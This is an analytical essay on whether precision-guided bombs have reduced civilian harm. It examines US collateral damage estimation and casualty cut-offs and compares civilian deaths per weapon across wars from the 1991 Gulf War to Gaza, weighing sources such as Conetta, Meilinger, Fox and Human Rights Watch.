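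Next, specialists pick a bomb that would destroy the headquarters, and an analyst estimates the harm to civilians. The estimate has up to five levels. At each of the first four, the analyst draws a danger area around the target and looks for civilians or civilian buildings inside it. If there are none, the analysis normally stops and the strike can go ahead. Otherwise, the analyst moves up a level, where the danger area is smaller but the attack has to meet tighter restrictions. The first area is wide enough for almost any conventional US weapon. The second is drawn for a guided weapon, and the third for a particular warhead and fuze. At the fourth level, the bomb has to explode inside the target or underground, where walls or soil absorb the fragments. It also has to approach from a set direction, because bombs tend to overshoot and do most of their damage ahead of them.

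If apartments still lie inside the danger area, the analyst goes to the fifth level and estimates how many civilians the strike would kill or injure:

estimated casualties = affected area × people per unit of area × casualty factor

The analyst takes the density from tables for each type of building by day and by night, unless surveillance of the actual street gives a better number. The casualty factor is 1 for people outdoors and for buildings that reach into the inner half of the danger radius, and 0.25 for buildings that reach only into the outer half. The analyst adds everything up and rounds up to the next whole number.

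The commander then compares the total with the casualty cut-off in the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when forces may attack. In an example from military practitioners in Just Security, an estimate of two civilian deaths might move the decision from a targeting team to a one-star general. Decisions on the most sensitive targets go to the defense secretary or the president. Whoever decides must also judge whether the expected harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. If it is, the attack is illegal no matter who approves it.

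The cut-off therefore mostly determines who decides whether to strike. The French armed forces' doctrine center describes its own estimate as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework" (CICDE, 2014). But asking a higher authority for approval takes time and risks a refusal, so a weapon that keeps the estimate under the cut-off makes a strike easier to order.

The American procedure favors guided weapons. Analysts cannot clear an unguided bomb at the second level, and the Joint Chiefs strongly discourage unguided bombs from the fourth level up. Under these rules, much of a city would be off limits to an air force with only unguided bombs, while one with guided bombs could keep adjusting the attack until the estimate was low enough. The Joint Chiefs also note that moving the aim point away from civilians sometimes lets planners use a larger warhead, so a change that makes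 an attack safer can also permit more destructive power.

### Accuracy, blast and the wrong building

The usual measure of a weapon's accuracy is circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the weapons land. The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), an ordinary bomb with a satellite guidance kit, was required to achieve 13 meters. If the misses follow a bell curve in each direction, one bomb in ten lands more than 24 meters from the aim point, and one in a hundred lands more than 34 meters away.

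JDAMs did better than that in combat. General Michael Moseley, who commanded the coalition's air forces in Iraq in 2003, said they missed by an average of 3 to 4 meters, about the length of the bomb (*Precision*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2003). Conetta argues in *Disappearing the Dead* (2004) that ordinary errors can still kill many people in a crowded district. Explosions in two Baghdad markets in March 2003 killed more than 70 people. Officials suggested that falling Iraqi air defense missiles might have caused them, but Conetta thinks coalition weapons were a much more likely cause.

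The danger areas in the damage estimate combine the possible miss with the reach of the blast, which circular error probable does not measure. By Conetta's figures, the blast from a 2,000-pound bomb reaches about 35 meters. If one simply adds the two distances, cutting the miss from 13 meters to 3 shrinks the danger radius from 48 meters to 38, and perfect aim would shrink it only to 35. Planners who want a much smaller radius need a smaller warhead. Accuracy makes one practical, because a bomb that lands on its target needs less explosive to destroy it.

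The measure also doesn't show whether a weapon is aimed at the right place. The Joint Chiefs note that most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentified targets. In 2015, a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Afghanistan run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, killing 42 staff and patients. *Mistakes in War* (2024) quotes the American commander's testimony to the Senate that his forces struck the hospital by mistake. Better aim would not have helped, because the crew hit the building they were aiming at. The damage estimate also leaves out malfunctions and people whose presence planners could not predict, such as those in passing cars, so civilians may die even when the estimate is low.

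### How accuracy becomes permission

Suppose a military target sits in a district with one person for every 100 square meters. A bomb with a danger radius of 40 meters would endanger an area of 5,027 square meters, which holds about 50 people. A more accurate bomb with a smaller warhead might have a danger radius of 20 meters, an area of 1,257 square meters that holds about 13 people. If the air force needs special approval for strikes that endanger more than 30 people, switching to the smaller bomb would let it attack the same target without that approval, even though the rule hasn't changed.

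The effect on total harm depends on what the commander would have done with only the large bomb. If a superior would have approved the strike anyway, using the small bomb endangers about 38 fewer people. If the superior would have refused, or the commander would never have asked, the small bomb endangers 13 people whom this air force would otherwise have left alone. Total harm rises only if the small bomb leads to more than three of these additional strikes for each strike in which it replaces the large one.

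The same cut-off also lets planners strike more crowded places with the small bomb. The casualty estimate reaches 30 at about 0.006 people per square meter with the large bomb and at 0.024, four times the density, with the small one. An air force that always struck in the most crowded districts the rule allowed would expect 30 casualties per strike with either bomb, so the gain in accuracy would not reduce the expected harm from each strike.

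This example counts everyone inside the circle, but the real method counts only a quarter of the people in buildings near the edge. Under the real method, the district would have to be more crowded before the large bomb exceeded the cut-off. If people were spread evenly, the count for the large bomb would still be four times the count for the small one.

### Weapons for city targets

Moseley described the same effect in a real war. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said guided weapons let planners choose urban targets in Iraq that they would otherwise have ruled out for fear of collateral damage. He added that taking the regime apart building by building had a powerful effect on the enemy.

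This is unusually direct evidence that accuracy widened the choice of targets, because it comes from the general who ran the air campaign, and he was praising the weapons. However, the magazine doesn't report how many targets he meant or how many civilians died in those strikes. It is also unclear what the coalition would have done without guided bombs. It might have left some of the buildings alone and taken others with artillery and street fighting, which could have killed more people.

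Brigadier General Stephen Goldfein, who oversaw the US Air Force's requirements for new weapons, told the magazine that opponents who cannot win a conventional fight put military targets near schools, religious sites and homes. This tactic could also increase demand for urban strikes, even if weapons stayed the same. In a few places in Iraq where any explosion would have done too much damage, aircraft dropped "concrete" bombs, which were inert training bombs with real guidance kits that did damage only by impact. Such a weapon can make a target possible to attack while adding very little danger to people nearby.

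The argument for smaller bombs grew stronger in 1999, when NATO bombed Belgrade during the war over Kosovo. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Smaller Bombs for Stealthy Aircraft* (2001), a senior officer said the AGM-130, an accurate 2,000-pound weapon, "was often the wrong weapon for Kosovo" because of the danger to civilians. Another official said most targets had needed less damage than they received. After the war, the Air Force sped up work on the Small Diameter Bomb, which weighs about 250 pounds.

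The Air Force wanted smaller munitions for more than sparing civilians. It had asked for them in 1997, two years before the war, because stealth aircraft carry their bombs inside and have little room. Officials expected the new bomb to let a stealth aircraft carry four times as many separately aimed weapons, and Brigadier General Daniel Leaf looked forward to getting through a list of targets faster. The smaller design thus reduced the harm from each bomb while increasing the number of targets a single flight could attack. The extra capacity leads to more strikes only if commanders want to hit more targets.

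*Chasing Success* (Sewall, 2016), a history of the Air Force's efforts to reduce civilian harm, describes a similar mix of motives. Civilian deaths in the 1990s had led political and military leaders to restrict air operations. Sewall argues that the Air Force worked to prevent such deaths because it wanted to keep airpower a tool of choice and have "maximum freedom of operations." She also credits the work with saving countless lives. The same work can do both, because a service that kills fewer bystanders per strike gives political leaders less reason to restrict its operations.

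The planned focused-lethality munition was meant more specifically for use in cities. Warwick reported in Flight International that the Air Force urgently wanted it to avoid unintended casualties when attacking terrorists there. It was a Small Diameter Bomb with a composite case that breaks into fibers instead of heavier metal fragments. The explosion also releases a dense metal powder that loses energy quickly, so the blast does not reach as far. The Air Force sought an initial $40 million and planned 50 weapons for 2006 to 2008. It expected to buy up to 450 more by 2012, far fewer than the 24,000 Small Diameter Bombs that Boeing was to build initially.

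A low-blast bomb has little advantage in open country, so buying one makes sense mainly for targets near civilians. But the purchase plans don't show whether the Air Force meant to strike more of those targets or to use the bomb on targets it would have hit anyway.

### The 30-death rule

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any planned strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved all of them, according to an internal military briefing described in *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002* (Gordon, 2003).

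Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting at the start of the war, gives different numbers in Salon's *When is an accidental civilian death not an accident?* (2007). He says planners began with about 300 targets above the limit, and the Air Force cut that number to about 25 by changing the angles, fuzes and sizes of the bombs. All of those were approved except a hotel and a ministry building that housed foreign journalists. Gordon's higher count may include strikes that commanders proposed after the war had begun, but neither account explains the difference.

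If Garlasco's figures are right, about 275 targets dropped below the limit while the limit stayed at 30, as in the invented example. Whether this led to more or fewer deaths depends on how many of those strikes the rule would have prevented. If Rumsfeld would have approved them anyway, as he did nearly all the others, the rule would have prevented very few, and redesigning the strikes almost entirely benefited Iraqi civilians. But approvals may have been nearly universal because commanders proposed only strikes they expected to pass. Moseley's remark about off-limits targets suggests that there were at least some strikes they did not propose.

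Governments can also allow more strikes by changing the rules for approving them. By 2016, the US commander in Iraq and Syria could order strikes expected to kill up to 10 civilians without asking Central Command, the headquarters for the region, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams (2016) that cited USA Today. That December, the military let his successor pass some approvals to lower levels of command. A spokesman quoted in The Cipher Brief said the change did not reflect a lower tolerance for civilian casualties. Neither change required more accurate bombs, so accuracy alone cannot explain growth in risky strikes during those years.

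The Pentagon has since removed the term for the cut-off from its doctrine, but the practitioners in Just Security point out that approval still depends on expected casualties. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that a fixed number forces officers to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable.

Like more accurate bombs, better damage forecasts can open targets to attack. Another Defense Daily article quotes the argument that a more accurate damage model would give commanders more freedom of action where the present one overestimates civilian casualties. The new model would also correct forecasts that are too low, so it could increase or decrease the total number of strikes.

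### Strikes on Iraq's leaders

In 2003, US aircraft carried out 50 hurried strikes meant to kill Iraqi leaders, and none killed its intended target. Human Rights Watch investigated four of the strikes in Iraq and found that they had killed 42 civilians.

Planners located some of the leaders by their satellite phones, whose coordinates were accurate only to within 100 meters. The caller could be anywhere in an area of 31,400 square meters, nearly 60 times the area of the JDAM's 13-meter circle, which covers about 530 square meters. The Joint Chiefs' method combines the two errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. With a bomb error of 24 meters and a phone error of 100 meters, the total error is 103 meters if both figures are treated as radii that cover 90 percent of cases. A perfectly accurate bomb would have reduced the total only to 100 meters.

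On April 7, a B-1 bomber dropped four 2,000-pound JDAMs on a house in the Mansur district of Baghdad where Saddam Hussein was reported to be. The attack came 45 minutes after the first word that he might be there, and it killed about 18 civilians. A Defense Department official told Human Rights Watch that planners did not have enough time to estimate the damage adequately.

In the Basra strike two days earlier, aircraft hit the house they were aiming at, apparently with a 500-pound laser-guided bomb, the smallest guided bomb then available. The blast also destroyed the homes on either side and killed 17 civilians. Coalition forces captured the target, General Ali Hassan al-Majid, alive in August. A smaller warhead might have saved the neighbors, and a senior official at Central Command told Human Rights Watch that the military needed one. But it would still have hit a house where, according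 to everyone the investigators interviewed, no Iraqi leader had been.

It is harder to show that accurate bombs caused these strikes. Commanders badly wanted to kill Saddam Hussein and might have bombed Mansur even with less accurate bombs. But an Air Force review of similar strikes in Afghanistan recommended studying how far technology was driving the doctrine for hitting fleeting targets. Human Rights Watch blamed a fascination with tracking phones and poor checks after each strike for letting the attacks continue long after they had begun to fail. The bombs' accuracy may have encouraged planners to put too much trust in the rest of the operation.

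### Strikes called off or reshaped

Military officers reply that the tools that make it possible to attack a target can also give commanders reason to spare it. Colonel Gary Crowder, deputy director of the command center that ran the air wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, told Salon in 2007 that "our default is not to drop." He said commanders called off the large majority of planned strikes that intelligence showed, with some certainty, were likely to kill civilians. Better cameras and intelligence had made the military more likely to hold its fire than in 2003.

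Human Rights Watch, a frequent critic of American air strikes, supports much of this. It found that most bombing in the 2003 Iraq war did little harm to civilians and that the damage estimates generally worked well for targets planned in advance. A Central Command official told its investigators that the review of high-casualty targets began with more than 11,000 aim points. Planners removed many and changed how they would attack many others, and aircraft ultimately hit 20 targets on the high-casualty list. In a later report on Afghanistan, Human Rights Watch agreed that planned strikes give pilots time to look for civilians and call off the attack.

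The reply is weaker for unplanned strikes. By 2007 most air strikes in both countries supported troops under fire, when there was no time for a formal estimate. Crowder acknowledged that most of the civilian deaths occurred in such strikes, and Human Rights Watch found the same pattern. Bombing also grew overall despite restraint in planned strikes. In the first half of 2007, US aircraft dropped more than three times as many bombs by weight on Iraq as in all of 2006.

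Nobody in these accounts counts the canceled strikes or compares them with the strikes that accuracy made possible, so the accounts cannot show which effect was larger. The military also did little to check its forecasts. Holewinski, who then led a group that helped civilian victims, told Salon that the military rarely assessed the actual harm after a strike. The New York Times later examined military records from Iraq and Syria and investigated on the ground there and in Afghanistan. It found hundreds of deaths that the military had not counted and many allegations that officers had dismissed with little investigation. If nobody compares forecasts with results, the forecasts can stay too low for years, and strikes that wrongly fall under the cut-off become easier to approve.

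## Civilian deaths as bombing became more accurate

The military seldom checked its forecasts of civilian harm, so journalists, academics and human rights investigators counted the deaths. Dividing their counts by the number of weapons used gives a rough figure for the harm per use in each war. Guided weapons grew from less than a tenth of the total in 1991 to about 60 percent in Afghanistan ten years later, but civilian deaths per weapon rose. If accuracy alone determined deaths per weapon, they would have fallen steeply.

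The table covers only civilian deaths from air attack and leaves out deaths from ground fighting. A dash marks a missing figure.

| War | Weapons | Share guided | Civilian deaths from the air | Deaths per 1,000 weapons | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | 250,000 | 3–8% | under 1,000 to 5,000 | under 4 to 20 | Armies in the field, plus targets in Baghdad |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 26,000 | 29–35% | 489–528 | 19–20 | 33 of 90 fatal incidents in dense urban areas |
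| Afghanistan, October–December 2001 | 12,000 | 60% | 1,000–1,300 | 83–108 | Rugged country, few fixed military targets |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | 29,199 | 68% | — | — | Probably under 4,000 weapons inside major cities and towns |
| Afghanistan, 2006 | 1,770 | — | 116 | 66 | Deaths mostly from strikes to help troops under fire |
| Afghanistan, 2007 | 3,572 | — | 321 | 90 | Deaths mostly from strikes to help troops under fire |
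| Yemen, 2015–2022 | over 25,000 raids | — | — | — | Farms, markets and water works as well as military sites |
| Mosul, 2016–2017 | — | — | — | — | Large city |
| Raqqa, 2017 | — | — | — | — | City of about 200,000 before the war |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | — | — | — | — | Cities, power stations and the front line |
| Gaza, since 2023 | — | — | — | — | About 21,000 people per square mile |

The number of weapons in 1991 comes from *'Smarter' bombs still hit civilians*, a 2002 Christian Science Monitor report that gives the guided share as 3 percent, while Fox gives 8 percent. Both death counts appear in *Sanctuary from Above*, by Phillip Meilinger, a retired Air Force pilot and military historian, who cites Greenpeace for the higher one and other researchers for the lower. For Kosovo, Human Rights Watch investigators spent three weeks in Serbia and Montenegro in August 1999, inspected more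 than 250 sites, and confirmed 90 incidents in which NATO bombs killed civilians. Conetta is the main source for 2001 and 2003. *When Airpower Kills Civilians*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, supplies the figures for 2006 and 2007, with deaths from Human Rights Watch and bomb counts from Air Force data.

We have no rate for the 2003 invasion because most estimates combine air and ground deaths. Iraq Body Count, an online database that Meilinger cites, separates them. It attributes about 9,500 civilian deaths to air strikes up to the end of 2008, and Meilinger's percentages imply that about 7,900 of those came before 2006. But the 7,900 deaths span nearly three years of bombing, so we cannot divide them by the number of weapons used in the six-week invasion.

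The gaps are worse for recent wars. Fox writes that most data on states' precision strikes are classified or undocumented. For civilian deaths in Mosul, he gives a range of 320 to 1,400 from the Pentagon and 10,000 to 11,000 from nongovernmental groups, and he concludes that open sources cannot show which side killed whom. Even for Israel's 12 days of air strikes on Iran in June 2025, casualty figures differed between the media, officials and humanitarian organizations, as Narges Qadirli notes in The Loop.

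The available rates depend on a small number of incidents. In February 1991, two laser-guided bombs worked perfectly and hit the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad, which the Pentagon had taken for a command center, killing 408 civilians. William Arkin, an expert on air war, told The Christian Science Monitor that this strike caused more than a tenth of all civilian deaths in that air war, which implies a total below about 4,100 and a rate of at most 16 deaths per 1,000 weapons. If the true total was under 1,000, the strike accounts for more than 40 percent of it. In Kosovo, 12 of the 90 incidents caused nearly two thirds of the deaths.

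The Monitor reported that civilian casualties per bomb rose from the Gulf War to Kosovo and again from Kosovo to Afghanistan. The size of the first increase depends on the estimate of Gulf War deaths. The rate rose almost fivefold or more if fewer than 1,000 civilians died in 1991, but hardly changed if Greenpeace's estimate of 5,000 is right. The second increase is larger and better documented.

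### Kosovo and Afghanistan

In *Operation Enduring Freedom* (January 2002), Conetta asked why fewer bombs had killed more civilians in Afghanistan than in Serbia and Kosovo. Pearce (2002) quotes the main numbers in *Afghanistan*, an article in the left-wing paper Green Left Weekly. NATO had used 23,000 weapons in 1999, and US forces had used at least 12,000 in Afghanistan by December 10, 2001. Conetta thought the Afghan death toll might be twice as high. That would make the rate of civilian deaths per weapon "perhaps four times higher," even though the share of weapons that were guided had roughly doubled.

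Part of Conetta's explanation is that the Air Force had shifted from laser-guided bombs toward cheaper satellite-guided ones, which can be used in large numbers but are less accurate. Half of all laser-guided bombs land within 3 to 8 meters of the aim point, compared with 10 to 13 meters for satellite-guided bombs. Conetta pointed out that going from 8 meters to 10 increases the area of the circle in which half the bombs land by more than 50 percent.

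That cause looks too weak to explain a fourfold rise, because most of the danger comes from the blast. If we again add the miss distance to the blast radius of a 2,000-pound bomb, increasing the miss from 8 meters to 10 enlarges the danger area by only about 10 percent. Going from the most accurate laser-guided bombs to the least accurate satellite-guided ones enlarges it by about 60 percent. Conetta also blamed cluster bombs, which scatter small explosives over a wide area. Aircraft dropped at least 1,210 of them in Afghanistan by the end of December, about a tenth of all weapons. But NATO had also used cluster bombs in 1999, and Human Rights Watch tied them to at least seven of the fatal incidents that year.

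The targets in Afghanistan and Yugoslavia differed more than the weapons did. Afghanistan had few barracks, bridges or headquarters to bomb, so pilots spent much of their time attacking fighters and vehicles that were hard to tell from civilians. In Yugoslavia, NATO bombed fixed sites in most of Serbia but mainly attacked moving forces in Kosovo, so comparing the two areas helps test how much the type of target matters. Human Rights Watch's counts give about 9 or 10 deaths per fatal incident in Kosovo and between 3 and 4 in the rest of Yugoslavia. In the deadliest cases, described in Human Rights Watch's *The Nato Air Campaign*, pilots bombed refugees on the road between Djakovica and Decan, killing 73, and a camp near Korisa, killing as many as 87. Pilots in Afghanistan mostly attacked the kind of target that had led to the most civilian deaths in Kosovo.

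Conetta puts even more weight on the purpose of the war. *Strange Victory*, published by the Project on Defense Alternatives, where he worked, argues that much of the harm came from deciding to topple the Taliban government first and relying on broad bombing to do it. It claims that special forces and a few selective strikes could have pursued Al Qaeda more slowly but with much less damage. In Kosovo, NATO wanted only to make Serbia stop its campaign, and the alliance's 19 members argued over targets. French officials resisted an attack on a party headquarters that planners expected to cause up to 250 civilian casualties in nearby apartments. Pentagon officials mocked this as war by committee, but Conetta observes that NATO's bombing killed far fewer civilians per bomb than the bombing of Afghanistan.

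American Journalism Review criticized his count and that of another academic, Marc Herold, for relying entirely on other people's reporting without separating careful reconstructions from rumor. The criticism fits Herold better. The Wilson Quarterly's *Friendly Fire* found that he used unconfirmed Taliban claims and an opinion piece that merely asserted 400 deaths. In his later work on Afghanistan and Iraq, Conetta relied on Western reports, weighed their reliability and removed likely fighters, which roughly halved the combined toll in press accounts.

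Other counts were lower or much higher. Global Exchange sent field workers to bombed areas and had listed 812 dead by July 2002. In Traynor's *Afghans Still Dying*, a senior Médecins Sans Frontières worker puts the toll at 2,000 to 3,000. Calculating rates for the later counts requires a later weapons total, and StrategyPage's *Afghanistan* (2002) reports 22,000 bombs by April 2002. The last column below compares each rate with Kosovo's, which was about 20 deaths per 1,000 weapons.

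| Afghan estimate | Civilian deaths | Weapons | Deaths per 1,000 | Multiple of Kosovo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meilinger's low figure, through 2002 | 500 | 22,000 | 23 | 1.1 |
| Global Exchange | 812 | 22,000 | 37 | 1.8 |
| Conetta | 1,000–1,300 | 12,000 | 83–108 | 4.2–5.4 |
| Herold | 3,767 | 12,000 | 314 | 16 |

Every estimate puts the rate of civilian deaths higher in Afghanistan than in Kosovo, though the lowest puts it only slightly higher. The Global Exchange figure is the fairest to compare with Kosovo, because investigators visited the sites in both wars. It suggests that the rate nearly doubled, and it is probably too low, since the group expected to find more deaths in remote areas. MERIP's *Victims of Circumstance* (2002) explains that a full count was difficult because snow and bad roads cut off whole regions and Afghan families bury their dead before sundown.

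Conetta's estimate of the increase is also too high if the Kosovo death count is too low. The Yugoslav government claimed at least 1,200 civilian deaths, which would raise the Kosovo rate to 46 and make the bombing of Afghanistan about twice as deadly per weapon. Human Rights Watch could verify fewer than half that number. Deaths per bomb almost certainly did not fall between the two wars, but Conetta's fourfold increase is only one plausible estimate.

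### Fewer bombs for each target

Counting civilian deaths per bomb makes accurate weapons look worse than they are, because an air force needs fewer of them to hit each target. If one guided bomb replaces 12 unguided ones, deaths per bomb can rise tenfold while deaths per target still fall.

We can roughly correct for this using StrategyPage's figures, which put the share of intended targets hit at about 75 percent in Afghanistan and about 40 percent in the 1999 Kosovo campaign. If those shares apply to individual bombs, Conetta's count gives 111 to 144 civilian deaths per 1,000 hits in Afghanistan, and Human Rights Watch's gives 47 to 51 in Kosovo. This narrows the gap to between two and three times, so fewer misses explain only part of it.

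Meilinger cites the political scientist Guenter Lewy, who attributed a quarter of Vietnamese civilian deaths to air attack and the rest, more than 440,000, to ground and naval forces. That implies roughly 147,000 deaths from the air. NATO's three weeks of bombing in Bosnia in 1995 killed 25 civilians, by the Serbian president's count, and its 78 days of bombing over Kosovo killed about 500. Meilinger attributes the drop to guided weapons, cautious rules and better sensors.

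Civilian deaths fell enormously after Vietnam, but the United States had also dropped far more bombs there. Fred Kaplan, a writer quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, calculated that the bombing over Kosovo killed as many civilians per ton of bombs as Rolling Thunder, a long American air campaign against North Vietnam. In his view, better accuracy "emboldened commanders" to aim at targets that required it, and they missed more often as a result. This is risk compensation, and if Kaplan is right, it offset the entire reduction in civilian deaths per ton that better accuracy could have brought.

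Kaplan and Meilinger can both be right. If civilian deaths per ton of bombs stay level but destroying each target takes far fewer tons, deaths per target destroyed still fall. Kaplan's comparison is also crude, because the two wars were 30 years apart and about two thirds of the weapons used in Kosovo were still unguided.

Meilinger counts 35 air strikes that harmed civilians in Afghanistan in 2006 and 2007. He puts this at two thirds of one percent of all strikes, but his total of 5,342 is the number of bombs that Air & Space Forces Magazine gives for those years. Since one strike can use several bombs, the true share of harmful strikes must be higher. The bombs killed 437 civilians, or 82 per 1,000 bombs, about four times the Kosovo rate. Harmful strikes were rare but killed an average of about a dozen people each.

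By Meilinger's count, 33 of the 35 were unplanned strikes to help troops in a firefight. Human Rights Watch's *Airstrikes* found only one planned strike that appeared to have caused civilian casualties in 2007, and none in 2008.

Civilian deaths from air strikes fell sharply during 2007, although no new bomb was introduced. Air strikes killed 49 civilians in the second half of the year, about a sixth of the year's total. Human Rights Watch suggested that strikes had moved to thinly populated mountains, where the Taliban then were, and that NATO may have changed its bombing policies. If a change in location or rules can cut deaths by four fifths in a few months, a similar change between two wars can easily hide the effect of a better weapon.

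Meilinger also argues that air strikes kill far fewer civilians than ground combat. He notes that they caused 11 percent of civilian deaths in Iraq through 2008, and only 2.6 percent after 2005. The share fell in large part because deaths from other causes rose. Although Meilinger writes that civilian deaths declined after 2005, his figures imply about 24,000 deaths before 2006 and 61,000 in the next three years. Air strike deaths did drop, from about 7,900 to 1,600, but by then the heavy bombing of the invasion was over. He concludes that the way to protect civilians is to keep ground troops out and rely on aircraft.

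### Strikes that have to be repeated

The United States tried something close to that in Raqqa in 2017. It sent few ground troops of its own and supported a local force, the Syrian Democratic Forces, with aircraft, armed drones and long-range fire. Fox quotes the research organization RAND as concluding that this approach shifted risk from American soldiers to the city's residents. The local troops called for strikes just as American troops would have, and relying on local troops did not help identify targets more accurately. The fighting destroyed 14 of Raqqa's 24 neighborhoods.

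Fox thinks the theory of precise bombing is at fault because it assumes that one accurate strike is enough. In his account of Mosul, Islamic State fighters tunneled between buildings. When a bomb hit the right house but did not kill them, they moved next door, and the coalition had to find them and strike again. Each strike exposed more people to the blast. A US Army study group similarly reported that destroying buildings in Mosul did not do comparable damage to the fighters inside.

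Other coalition practices added to the destruction. Iraqi troops often hesitated to advance, so the coalition bombed unimportant targets to raise their morale. It also used "roof knocking," in which a small explosion above a building warns the people inside to leave before the attack. Fox says this failed in Mosul and wasted weapons. The battle lasted more than eight months and destroyed over 40,000 homes.

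Fox concludes from this that wars with guided weapons do about as much damage as wars without them. He acknowledges that he cannot show this with numbers, because nobody can rerun Mosul with unguided bombs. He cites an estimate from the Gulf War that one ton of guided weapons replaced 12 to 20 tons of unguided ones. If a ton of either kind does equal harm, the coalition would have had to hit each target at least 12 times with guided bombs for his conclusion to hold. Fox answers that the Gulf War was a single desert campaign and that later wars have not delivered the promised savings. But he gives no count of repeated strikes, and attackers with unguided bombs also have to strike again when their targets survive.

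Fox's evidence supports the narrower claim that accurate bombs did not spare a crowded city when used against determined fighters there. He acknowledges that precise weapons live up to their reputation better in raids on terrorists than in large battles.

### Who gives the orders

Marius Bales and Max Mutschler, researchers at a German institute for conflict studies, argue in *A New Autocratic Way of War* (2025) that the weapon matters less than the government that uses it. They say civilian deaths hurt democratic leaders politically, through elections and a free press. Autocrats face much less of this pressure, so they can use accurate weapons to hit civilians on purpose.

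The main case in a 2026 article in The Loop is Yemen, where Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates carried out more than 25,000 air raids between 2015 and 2022. The article cites the Yemen Data Project, which found that more than a third of the raids hit civilian sites, including farms, fishing boats, hospitals and wells. Researchers could not identify the target in another 39 percent. That means at most 28 percent hit military targets, so more than half of the raids with a known target hit civilian sites.

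Bales and Mutschler interpret this as a strategy to make life unlivable in areas under the Houthis, the movement the two countries were fighting. They argue that carpet bombing a farm or a well would have wasted bombs, and that precise weapons made such attacks practical. If they are right, accuracy did increase harm in Yemen, but not through risk compensation, because the coalition had no wish to keep civilians safe. It used the weapons more widely because they were efficient.

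The paper gives two pieces of evidence that politics made the difference. The same air forces struck more carefully in Syria, where they followed American rules. And in Yemen, attacks on civilian sites declined after the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi brought international scrutiny, then rose again when UN monitoring weakened. Other things differed too. Yemen was the two countries' own war, with different aims from the campaign in Syria, and the intensity of the fighting in Yemen changed over the years. But in both comparisons, the air forces' behavior changed more than their weapons did.

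Russia's strikes on Ukraine fit the same argument. Bales and Mutschler describe a cruise missile that destroyed a power substation in Mykolaiv and left the surrounding apartment blocks standing but without heat, light or water. Counting only deaths from air strikes would make this strike look nearly harmless. Fox lists Russian strikes that killed people at a train station in Kramatorsk and a shopping mall in Kremenchuk, and finds that Russia used guided weapons much as it used unguided ones.

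Gaza is the hardest case for the theory that autocracies are more likely than democracies to aim at civilians, because Israel is a democracy and its campaign has killed a very large number of people. The theory's proponents reply that checks on Israel's leaders have weakened, and that the military has accepted high expected casualties and a broader definition of a military target. They also mention target lists generated with the help of AI. This reply could excuse any failure of the theory, since a democracy that kills many civilians can always be described as eroding. The theory is safest as a claim about intent, because democracies also kill many civilians in war, as the 2025 article concedes.

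Population density is a simpler explanation for much of the harm in Gaza. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in an Urban Environment* (2024) gives a density of about 21,000 people per square mile and notes that Hamas fighters dress as civilians and operate from civilian buildings. Conetta estimated 250 to 500 people per square mile in the areas outside Baghdad where much of the 2003 war took place. At those average densities, less than one person would be within 35 meters of a 2,000-pound bomb in those parts of Iraq, compared with about 31 in Gaza. A weapon with half that radius would still endanger about 8 people in Gaza, at least ten times as many as the larger bomb would in the Iraqi countryside.

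The Lieber Institute article warns against judging a bomb's danger to civilians by its weight, since detonating it underground can protect people nearby, but it accepts that guided weapons can still cause extensive civilian harm in cities. So even a very accurate air force can kill many civilians in Gaza, and the number depends on which targets it considers worth those deaths.

### Why the counts cannot isolate the weapon

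A statistical study could isolate the effect of accuracy by comparing many wars and holding everything else constant, but the table gives rates for only three major campaigns and two later years in Afghanistan. The aims, terrain, enemy, rules and quality of the counting all changed between those campaigns, so there are more possible causes than wars to compare. More complete data from recent wars would help, but two deeper problems would remain.

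Air forces save guided weapons for targets near civilians. Human Rights Watch identified the weapon in 28 of the 90 fatal incidents in Kosovo, and 21 of those 28 involved guided weapons, although only about a third of all weapons used were guided. This does not mean guided bombs are more dangerous than unguided ones, because NATO used them on bridges and on targets in and around Belgrade, where unguided bombs would probably have done more harm.

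Accuracy can also affect where a war is fought. If commanders attack cities because their bombs are accurate, comparing city strikes only with other city strikes will hide this effect, but ignoring the setting will attribute to accuracy the deaths in wars that moved into cities for other reasons. The enemy can also respond to accurate weapons. Fox cites the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, who argued that a side without precise weapons may resort to illegal tactics to protect itself. Islamic State held civilians as shields in Mosul and Raqqa, and there is some evidence that Serbian forces did so at Korisa. Some of the crowding around targets may therefore be a reaction to accurate weapons, but armed groups hid among civilians long before those weapons existed.

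Changes in war aims also make it harder to tell how accuracy affected civilian deaths. In May 2017, just before the battle for Raqqa, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis announced that US forces would surround and annihilate Islamic State's fighters instead of letting them escape. He said the rules of engagement would stay the same. Trapping fighters inside a city could lead to more deaths there even with the same bombs and rules.

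The most informative comparisons come from within a single war or a single air force, such as planned strikes compared with hurried ones in Afghanistan, or Saudi and Emirati pilots in Yemen compared with the same air forces in Syria. The weapons stayed roughly the same while the time, the place or the chain of command changed, and the harm changed a great deal. These comparisons are good evidence that procedures and politics matter, but they cannot show the effect of accuracy because none of them changes the weapon while keeping the rules fixed.

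### Older weapons, earlier wars, no war

Precision weapons look much better when compared with older weapons used for the same strikes. About 7,200 of the first 12,000 weapons used in Afghanistan were guided. At the Gulf War rate of roughly 12 to 20 unguided bombs for each guided weapon, replacing them would have taken about 86,000 to 144,000 unguided bombs of similar weight. Even at Kosovo's low rate of about 20 deaths per 1,000 weapons, those bombs would have killed some 1,600 to 2,900 civilians, more than Conetta counted for the whole campaign. The calculation is rough, and no commander would have dropped that many bombs on Afghanistan. But it makes Meilinger's case hard to dismiss where the targets would have been the same anyway.

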